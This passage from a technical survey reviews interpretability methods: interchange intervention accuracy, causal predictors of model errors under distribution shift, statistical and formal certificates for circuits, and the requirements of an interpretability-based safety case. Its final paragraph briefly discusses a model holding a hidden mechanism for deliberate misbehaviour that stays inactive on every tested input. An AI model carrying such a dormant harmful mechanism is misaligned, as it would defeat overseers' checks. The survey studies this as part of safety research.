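5. Repeat with other verified prompts. The new prompt's score is the share of them on which the model and the algorithm agree.

In a formula, with s for the new prompt, b₁ to b_k for the verified prompts and v for the inferred value,

score(s) = (1/k) × Σ 1[ N(bᵢ, s) = A(bᵢ, v) ].

This is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a single source input. Averaging it over many new prompts gives the IIA for old bases and new sources, one of the four combinations worth testing separately. Another version of the score uses the probability of the predicted words instead of counting matches. If an algorithm has several variables, Huang and colleagues check them one at a time.

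They also allow a different first step, in which the researcher works out the variable's value from the new prompt rather than from the model's answer. The two versions miss different errors:

| What happens on the new prompt | Model's answer | Score with the value from the model's answer | Score with the value from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variable is right and the model uses it | right | high | high |
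| The variable is right, but a later step fails | wrong | low | high |
| The variable lies between two values | right or wrong | middling | middling |
| The variable is clearly wrong | wrong | high | low |

If the method takes the value from the model's answer, it cannot detect when the model has firmly stored the wrong value, because the verified prompts then go wrong in the same way. Taking the value from the prompt solves this, but running the algorithm on the prompt already gives the correct answer, so no prediction is needed. The version that uses the model's answer is therefore the one that matters in practice.

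Counterfactual simulation requires k extra runs for each new prompt. Value probing, the second method, avoids them. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on verified inputs to read the variable's value from its subspace, and use the classifier's confidence on a new input as the score. Low confidence suggests that the activations lie between two values. Huang and colleagues also expect low confidence when the activations lie far from those of any verified input, but this is less certain, because a linear classifier often becomes more confident further from its boundary.

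### Five tasks and ten shifts

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

- giving the name that occurs only once
- deciding whether a price is within a range, as in the Alpaca experiments
- naming the country of a city
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from

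Nobody has an algorithm that covers both abstract algebra and international law, so the high-level model for MMLU contains only a variable that all the questions share, the position of the chosen option.

For each task, Huang and colleagues chose two shifts, such as typos, translation or rewording, that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task the same. They tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

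The two main competing methods were confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its own output. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers, so unlike the other methods it needs examples of errors. The table shows six of the ten shifts and, for confidence, the best of four versions on each shift.

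| Shift | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at the last prompt position | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese characters | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries: translated template | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU: misleading extra option | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
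| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation came first on eight of the ten shifts. It lost clearly to confidence on longer Harry Potter passages, a shift that hardly affected the model's accuracy. It also finished narrowly behind a probe on MMLU questions with options labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B.

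The reported average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods is a difference in AUC-ROC points. The best single earlier method, a version of the confidence score, averages about 0.72 over the ten shifts, and counterfactual simulation averages about 0.86. Picking the best earlier method separately for each shift would give an average of 0.80 and reduce the gain to about six points, but that choice requires labelled examples of the new inputs.

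On familiar inputs, ordinary probes were often as good as counterfactual simulation. On price ranges, the probe at the last prompt position scored 0.955, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. It fell to 0.627 when only the currency symbol changed, presumably because it had learned signs of error specific to the original prompts. Probing at the places that DAS found for the causal variables helped somewhat, raising the average over the ten shifts from 0.71 at the last prompt position to 0.78. The rest of counterfactual simulation's gain comes from running the swaps. Value probing averaged only about 0.75.

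Another experiment increased the shift gradually. Each prompt gave two example cities from the same country, each paired with that country's name, and then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. A warning signal that remains reliable as accuracy falls is especially useful, since people need one most when a model is making more mistakes.

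The scores still overstate how well error prediction would work for a user. AUC-ROC measures only ranking, so a user also has to choose a threshold, and one chosen on familiar inputs may not suit new ones. Errors are also much rarer in ordinary use than in the balanced test sets. If a model is right 96% of the time, a threshold that catches 80% of its errors but also flags 20% of its right answers would produce six false alarms for every error caught.

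### Why IIA and prediction come apart

Huang and colleagues compared many candidate locations for a variable in the network. Locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted errors better, but once IIA was close to 1, further increases made no difference. Some variables in early layers had high IIA but predicted errors poorly.

A simplified version of the score explains this pattern. Suppose every input either passes or fails the check. Let r be the share of right answers that pass, and w the share of wrong answers that pass. Then

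AUC-ROC = 1/2 + (r − w)/2.

IIA measured on correctly answered inputs reflects r but gives no information about w. If w stays at 0.2 while r rises from 0.6 to 1, AUC-ROC rises from 0.70 to 0.90, so improving the alignment improves the prediction. Once r is 1, AUC-ROC equals 1 − w/2, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

For an early variable, w may be nearly as high as r. In the price task, the model has to read the item's price whether or not it then compares it correctly. A subspace that holds the price could therefore pass every swap test and still be useless for predicting errors. Huang and colleagues explain their early-layer cases this way, since the model easily computes such variables whether its final answer is right or wrong. They suggest that when two alignments have similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that better predicts errors.

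This criterion also guards against alignments that do nothing, such as those that can score well on sorted inputs. Such an alignment gives similar scores to right and wrong answers, so its AUC-ROC stays near 0.5 unless errors happen to correlate with particular answers.

### A second test, on computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tried both methods on a harder problem. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct, answering only yes or no. Their balanced accuracy was poor, between 57% and 74%, so it would be useful to know which judgements to trust.

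The high-level model has one variable, the network's internal verdict. Campos and colleagues used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace for it, then copied each new verdict into 16 verified runs and measured how strongly those runs adopted it. The table gives the AUC-ROC for predicting whether a verdict is right. For "New language", they fitted the method on programs in one of Python, C++ or Java and tested it on programs in another.

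| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, this supports the earlier finding. The probe's score fell by 0.09 in a new language, while the causal methods' scores fell by only 0.03. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, which is modest but statistically significant. Random subspaces of the same size did much worse, so the advantage does not come only from using few dimensions. For gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly beat the best alternative.

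Changing the kind of programming problem hurt performance more. When Campos and colleagues fitted the methods on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, all the trained methods for Qwen fell slightly below chance. In the opposite direction, the causal methods did about as well as confidence.

Counterfactual simulation had no advantage over value probing on Qwen, unlike in Huang and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the verdict is almost the same as the answer. Campos and colleagues looked for it in late layers at the last prompt position, so the model has little computation left to do after a swap. The choice of variable may also explain the modest scores. If a judge strongly represents a wrong verdict, swapping it into the verified runs will affect them as strongly as a right one would, and the method will count that as evidence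 that the verdict is right.

It is also unclear how much the methods detect about individual judgements. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem, and some problems were harder to judge than others. Among programs for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen scored only about 0.62 in a new language. Most of the causal methods' advantage therefore came from identifying problems on which the judge is unreliable. In the tasks with cities and names, the methods may likewise be detecting difficult inputs, since obscure cities are presumably harder whatever mechanism the model uses.

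High IIA again did not guarantee good predictions. In three layers of gpt-oss, IIA was between 0.91 and 0.95, but value probing in a new language scored between 0.52 and 0.58, no better than with random subspaces. Two earlier layers gave better predictions despite an IIA of only 0.54 to 0.64. In Qwen, layers with an IIA of 0.95 remained informative, so IIA alone was not enough to tell which model's subspaces would be useful.

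### Whether only causal features can predict errors

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate its behaviour. Their own results fit this, but other results suggest the claim is too strong. When Campos and colleagues predicted whether the program was correct, rather than what the verdict would be, neither causal method beat the best non-causal one in a new language. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found that they could predict how small transformers trained on brackets would behave on unfamiliar inputs by observing them without intervening.

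Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a more direct conflict between causal influence and generality. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate true from false statements of five types, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fictional stories. Some directions in the activations separated true from false across many domains, and others did so in only one. Pushing the activations along the narrow directions strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along the most general direction slightly weakened it.

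That doesn't refute Huang and colleagues. Ying and colleagues found the general direction by training on all the domains together, so its success on them isn't evidence that it would work on a new one. Probes trained on one type of truth did transfer to the other four types, but were close to chance on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. Adding a direction to the activations is also a cruder intervention than copying in a value from another input. The evidence suggests that a feature's causal role is a helpful clue to whether it will remain predictive under a shift, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to do so.

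### From a working mechanism to a right answer

Predicting errors this way relies on inferring that the network's answer is probably right if a new input engages the verified mechanism and probably wrong if it doesn't.

The second inference fails when a model has another way to get the right answer. In the middle of long lists, for example, models often rely on names and pointers instead of position. A check based only on the position variable could flag many correct answers as errors. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that such cases were too rare on their tasks to spoil the ranking, but several of those tasks have short prompts and a narrow range of possible answers.

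The first inference holds only if the mechanism is correct for the new input as well as the old ones. Many of the bracket networks followed the equal-count rule, which wrongly accepts `())(()`. If a researcher copied the result of the count comparison from that sequence into verified runs, the network would answer "balanced" in all of them, just as it did for the original sequence. The score would be perfect even though the answer is wrong, because the network does follow the equal-count rule, but that rule doesn't fit the task.

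Huang and colleagues avoid this by defining shifts relative to the task's mechanism. They change only what should be irrelevant, such as the language of the names, so an algorithm that was correct before stays correct. This is a reasonable way to test whether irrelevant changes disrupt a mechanism, but it leaves out shifts that change what the right answer depends on. If the price range were in dollars and the item's price in pounds, a model that compared the numbers without converting them could use both of its usual checks and still be wrong.

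The method also needs a task with right and wrong answers, because errors on an open-ended request can't be labeled when there is no agreed answer. The Harry Potter task comes closest to a question about safety, since it tests whether a model follows an instruction to withhold information, but the experimenters still knew exactly what the model should do. The score also does not predict what the model will do instead when it goes wrong.

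Finally, every score requires running the model on the input. Someone deploying a model could use the scores to send doubtful answers to a person for checking, but couldn't use them to approve a class of prompts in advance. Averaging scores over a sample of unlabelled inputs might show whether performance is slipping. *Inside-Out* takes a related approach with vision transformers, using their circuits to choose between models before deployment and to monitor performance under distribution shift afterwards, without labelled data. An average still requires a sample of the new inputs, and it can miss a rare type of input on which the model fails.

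## Certificates and the inputs they cover

An average over a sample of inputs only estimates how well a network and its explanation agree. A certificate guarantees that they agree to at least a stated level, on stated inputs and under stated interventions. Some certificates are statistical and have a small, known probability of being wrong. Others are proofs that hold for every input in a set. So far, proofs exist only for small networks. Statistical certificates work for networks of any size but cover only the distribution from which the researcher sampled.

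### Confidence intervals for IIA

In Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, the researcher declares an input distribution and an intervention distribution, draws n independent tests from them, and gives each test a score between 0 and 1. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|average score − true IIA| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

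A margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires about 18,400 tests. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, although each test takes more computation on a large model. The tests must not include any pairs used to train the alignment map.

The formula also assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. In practice, people check the results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough, and each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often one checks. The simplest kind divides the 5% risk, δ, among all possible stopping points. The interval after n tests gets a share of 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The table shows the effect at 95% confidence.

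| Margin | Tests needed if n is fixed in advance | Tests needed with repeated checking |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | about 740 | about 4,200 |
| ±0.02 | about 4,600 | about 31,100 |
| ±0.01 | about 18,400 | about 139,000 |

These numbers are high because Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as possible. When IIA is close to 1, nearly every test has the same result, and a method that takes this into account needs far fewer tests. Asiaee uses one based on betting. For each candidate value of IIA, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the test results at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. In that case, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the researcher can rule out every candidate for which the gambler reaches that amount. In Asiaee's experiments, this method typically cut the number of tests by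 a factor of 10 to 30.

Searching over many alignments requires a further correction, because the best of many scores is partly luck. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of candidate alignments. With 1,000 combinations of layer and position, each would need about 53,000 tests for a margin of ±0.01, if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. That is less than three times the number needed when there is only one candidate, but the total is about 53 million tests.

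### Looking for failures without distorting the score

A researcher who notices a type of failure will want to test more cases like it, but a plain average of the results would then understate IIA. Asiaee solves this by drawing some of the interventions from the declared distribution and the rest from wherever failures seem likely, then weighting each result to correct for the change in frequencies.

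In the three-number network with y = 0 in 95% of inputs, the hypothesis is that the first unit holds x + y. If the researcher draws half of the source inputs from the declared distribution and half only from inputs where y is not 0, sources with nonzero y make up 52.5% of the total instead of 5%, and the unweighted average falls to about 45%. To correct this, the researcher gives each result from a source with nonzero y a weight of 0.05/0.525, or about 0.1, and every other result a weight of 0.95/0.475, or 2. The weighted average is 90%, the correct IIA for the declared distribution.

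In Asiaee's experiments, a sampler that used earlier failures to look for new ones needed more tests than ordinary sampling. Showing that one abstraction's IIA was below 0.70 took a median of 118 tests with this sampler and 88 with ordinary sampling. Certifying that another abstraction's IIA was at least 0.90 took 3,800 tests with this sampler and 1,217 with ordinary sampling. The main benefit of looking for failures is probably that the researcher sees more of them and can work out what they have in common.

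### How many units to swap

Asiaee's main experiment shows how strongly a certificate depends on the declared interventions. The network classifies MNIST handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 512 units. The high-level model is a smaller network that keeps only some of the units in the second hidden layer, rather than a human-readable algorithm. Each test takes two images, swaps each of the kept units with probability p, and checks whether the original and smaller networks still give the same answer. The table shows IIA for three ways of reducing the layer to 256 units.

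| How the layer was reduced | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Replace units with fitted combinations of others | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Remove units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With p = 0.1, the betting method certified an IIA of at least 0.90 for the best of these abstractions after 64 tests, while the Hoeffding method needed 1,141. With p = 0.5, none of the smaller networks came close to 0.90. Neither value of p is the correct one, but a smaller p makes the test easier to pass, because as p approaches zero the swaps change nothing and IIA becomes ordinary agreement between the two networks. At p = 0.1, even removing half of the units at random gives a score of 0.954.

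The score can also depend on how disagreement is measured. In a further test with p = 0.5, one abstraction scored 0.674 when Asiaee counted matching answers and 0.578 when Asiaee compared the networks' probabilities, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. With p at 0.2 or below, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that returned after restoring a circuit's activations in a run on a corrupted prompt. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered between 96% and 97% on average. Certifying a recovery of at least 90% took just over 100 prompts, which is few enough for routine use, but the certificate covers only prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test.

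A valid certificate can still mislead. For example, if every input has y = 0, 18,400 tests will certify an IIA of at least 99% for the mistaken hypothesis that the first unit holds x + y. The total variation bound extends a certificate to slightly different distributions, but not to inputs that never occur in the declared one. Asiaee similarly distinguishes estimating a quantity accurately from knowing that it is the right quantity, and the method solves only the first problem.

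### Guarantees for shifts of limited size

The distributionally robust method of Felekis and colleagues starts from samples of the random noise in two causal models, one detailed and one simple. It guards against every distribution within a chosen distance ε of these samples, where distance is the root-mean-square amount the samples must move to match the other distribution. Moving every sample by ε therefore gives the same distance as moving 1% of them by 10ε and leaving the rest in place.

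The goal is a linear map T from the detailed model's states to the simple model's states. Training alternates between two steps. One looks for the shift within the allowed distance that makes the error largest, and the other adjusts T to reduce that error. In symbols, the aim is

minimise over T: the maximum, over shifts of size at most ε, of the average squared error over interventions.

They also prove an upper limit on the worst case. If the root-mean-square error on the original samples is e for every intervention, then after any allowed shift it is at most

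e + ε_simple + ε_detailed × ‖T‖,

where the two ε's are the sizes of the shifts allowed in the two models and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. For example, with e = 0.1, no shift in the simple model, ε_detailed = 0.5 and ‖T‖ = 2, the error is at most 1.1. In the general version of the method, the calculation adds the shift directly to each variable and holds the contribution of its causes fixed. The limit therefore doesn't fully account for shifts that grow as they pass from cause to effect.

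To help researchers choose ε, Felekis and colleagues derive a value from the number of samples. The value is large enough that the distribution behind the samples probably lies within the allowed distance. This accounts for the error caused by limited data, but not for how far future inputs will differ from past ones. When there are many variables, the value also shrinks very slowly as samples are added. With six variables, halving it takes 64 times as many samples.

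They tested this value and others. The table compares the results with those of the same method without any allowance for shifts. Lower numbers are better, and they are comparable only within a row. "Best ε" is the value that did best in that setting, so someone choosing in advance might do worse.

| Test | No allowance | ε from the theory | Best ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery manufacturing data with added noise | 320.2 | 297.2 | 268.4 |
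| Images of coloured digits with added noise | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 |
| The same images rotated by 30° | 1,780.9% | 101.7% | 28.0% |
| The same images rotated by 90° | 3,585.9% | 106.4% | 30.7% |
| Lung cancer simulation with some interventions matched wrongly | 305.5 | 459.1 | 304.1 |
| Lung cancer simulation with unexpected nonlinear effects | 338.7 | 500.1 | 327.4 |

Allowing for shifts made a very large difference on the images. The results for the theoretical ε are still poor under rotation, because a map that always predicted the average would have an error of at most 100%. In the lung cancer simulation, the theoretical ε was worse than no allowance, and the best ε gave only a small improvement. The theoretical ε was about three times the best ε for the images, but less than a thirtieth of the best ε for the lung cancer simulation. The tests with rotation and with wrong models are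 purely experimental, since they break assumptions the guarantee depends on.

The method cannot yet certify an explanation of a language model. It requires a linear map, known causal graphs for both models and a known correspondence between their interventions. It also requires a distance under which nearby inputs are alike, which is hard to define for text. For example, adding the single word "not" to a prompt can reverse the right answer.

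### Proofs about every possible input

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, because it works from the network's weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. It received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest, so there were 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

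The networks solve this task in a simple way. They pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number that gets the most attention. A proof can use this structure to avoid testing every input:

1. Fix the largest number in the sequence and the last one.
2. Consider only sequences in which any remaining positions hold the largest number or copies of one smaller number.
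3. Check that the network answers these sequences correctly.
4. Use a property of attention to show that a sequence with a mixture of smaller numbers is also safe if the network is right on each of the corresponding simple sequences.

The number of cases now grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. Further shortcuts replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and use the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. The table gives average results for some of these strategies.

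| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same with cruder limits on the errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The savings in computation grow quickly with input length. Going from four numbers to ten makes the number of possible inputs about 69 billion times as large, but by the formula of Gross and colleagues, the computation needed to check the simple sequences grows only about sixfold.

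The proof counts an input as correct only if the calculation confirms it, so a mistaken explanation leads to a weak bound rather than a false theorem. This is an advantage over IIA, where a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. However, the theorem bounds how often the network gives the right answer, not how often it agrees with an algorithm after a swap. Gross and colleagues note that their approach works for any score, so one could in principle prove a bound on IIA by treating each pair of base and source inputs as a single input.

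Even these proofs depend on an input distribution. The 95.3% bound applies when all 16.8 million inputs are equally common, and it would be lower if the unconfirmed ones became more frequent. Only a proved accuracy of 100% would hold for every distribution over these inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations of networks, likewise describes compact proofs as bounds on accuracy over a given data distribution.

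The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that small errors compound. Gross and colleagues could closely approximate the product of several weight matrices. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof became useless. For example, if each layer could triple an error, the worst-case bound for an initial error of 0.001 would be about 59 after ten layers, even if the errors nearly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

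Later work extended the approach to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how networks add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and gives a formal proof for a type of layer that the networks of Gross and colleagues didn't have. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine operations such as reorderings of five objects. The 120 reorderings form only 14,400 pairs, so it is easy to test every input, and the proofs serve mainly to compare explanations. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, which is evidence that it captures more of what the networks do.

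Language models are much harder to certify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even a proof whose length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size would involve over 100 trillion cases, and that kind of proof was for a network with a single layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) said that verifying interesting properties of large general systems would require a level of understanding "well beyond" what the field could then provide.

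### Circuits that provably match a network near chosen images

One can prove that a circuit matches the full network in a small region of inputs rather than on every input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for image networks. They start from three images of the same class and allow every pixel to change by up to a fixed small amount, which gives infinitely many inputs, too many to check by sampling. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that receives a single image and produces both outputs. They then use a neural network verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance on these inputs.

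Their search begins with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof succeeds. They compared the resulting circuits with those from an ordinary search, which checks only the three images. The table shows how many of the ordinary circuits match the network throughout the region. All the circuits from the new method match it there by construction.

| Images | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that match throughout | Time for an ordinary search | Time with proofs |
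|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |

Most circuits that matched the network on the three images therefore failed on some slightly altered version of them. The proved circuits were only a little larger. For everyday objects, they averaged 19.2 components instead of 16.5.

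For the three classification tasks, the guarantee covers only the network's score for the correct class. The circuit and the network could still predict different classes if their scores for a wrong class differed enough. The region is also very small compared with the shifts discussed so far, and doesn't include even another photograph of the same object. Each set of three images needs its own circuit and proof.

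A second type of proof is closer to causal abstraction. When researchers test a circuit, they have to give the parts outside it some value, such as zero or an average. Hadad and colleagues prove that if those parts take any values that some image in the region produces, the circuit's output stays close to the network's. This addresses a gap in IIA, which can miss the influence of an omitted part that stays inactive in every test. A part that is inactive throughout the region would still go undetected. These proofs took up to 90 minutes.

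The method is slow because its verification program has to solve a problem that is NP-hard for networks of this kind, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. The basic search needs one proof attempt per component. A more thorough search, which repeats until no single component can be removed, may need a number of attempts that grows with the square of the number of components. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verification programs improve, but acknowledge that these programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

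### Certifying that a circuit is stable

The word "certified" can also refer to a property other than agreement with the network. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that their circuit stays the same if someone makes a few changes to the dataset used to find it. They delete a random selection of examples, search for a circuit, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the components that the search selects almost every time. The number of changes that the guarantee covers is

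r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down,

where p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is how consistently the search must select a component. In the main experiments with images, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, so r was 1. The guarantee, which holds with 99.9% confidence, thus covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. With larger datasets and other settings, r was as high as 59.

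The method works with any circuit-search method and adds little to the running time, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to GPT-2 small and to standard image classifiers. They also report that the circuits do well on unfamiliar images, an experimental result that the certificate doesn't cover. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60%, and certified circuits 94%.

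This is weaker evidence about the full network than it sounds. If the circuits are right on 94% of the photographs and the network is right on 7%, the two give different answers on at least 87%. Anani and colleagues also test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. The circuits do not describe what the network does with these photographs, though they may have isolated useful features.

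### What a safety argument would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, discusses the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety". It treats a safety case based on such analysis as a future possibility, and says the analysis would have to hold on inputs unlike those used to develop it. It reports two encouraging signs. Features found using only text also responded to images, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded to discussions of them and to vulnerable code. The study warns against inferring too much from these results. Recognising a concept in a new kind of input is also a weaker property than following the same algorithm on that input.

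Two surveys from 2026 are similarly cautious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested, and recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence. *EvalSafetyGap* argues that studies tracing a model's refusals to particular directions or layers can suggest what to test on new attacks or later versions of the model, but don't certify that the model is safe overall.

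An argument that relied on a causal abstraction would need evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour as well as its IIA. People use a deployed model without swaps, but runs without swaps make up only 0.1% of the pairs in the three-digit example. A network could therefore, in principle, have an IIA of 99.9% and still disagree with the algorithm on every ordinary run. The untrained Pythia models came close to this.

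The argument would also have to show that the inputs in deployment belong to the set that the certificate covers. Suppose a proof covers every prompt in some domain, and 98% of real prompts fall within it. A service that receives 10 million prompts a day would then have no guarantee for 200,000 of them. The system could refuse those prompts or pass them to a person, but only if it can recognise them. Checking inputs one by one, as Huang and colleagues do, might help with that. A statistical certificate also requires the prompts within the domain to occur in roughly the declared proportions.

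Those proportions mean little if some users are trying to cause a failure, because an attacker who finds one prompt in a million that breaks the abstraction can send it repeatedly. The argument then needs a worst-case guarantee over every input such users could send. Proofs provide this only for small networks or small regions of input space. Distributionally robust methods limit the average error after a shift in the input distribution, but the error on a single input can still be large.

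A model that agrees with the algorithm can still be wrong on new inputs if the algorithm is wrong on them, as the equal-count rule was for brackets. Someone therefore has to argue separately that the algorithm's behaviour is acceptable wherever people will use the model.

The most ambitious claim would be that a model has no mechanism that could make it deliberately behave badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists this as a claim interpretability might one day establish. One good abstraction of the model's normal behaviour would not be enough, because a harmful mechanism could lie in the parts the abstraction omits and stay inactive on every tested input. Hadad and colleagues take a step in this direction with proofs that allow the omitted parts to vary, but these proofs cover only networks with at most 72 components and values that arise near a few chosen images.
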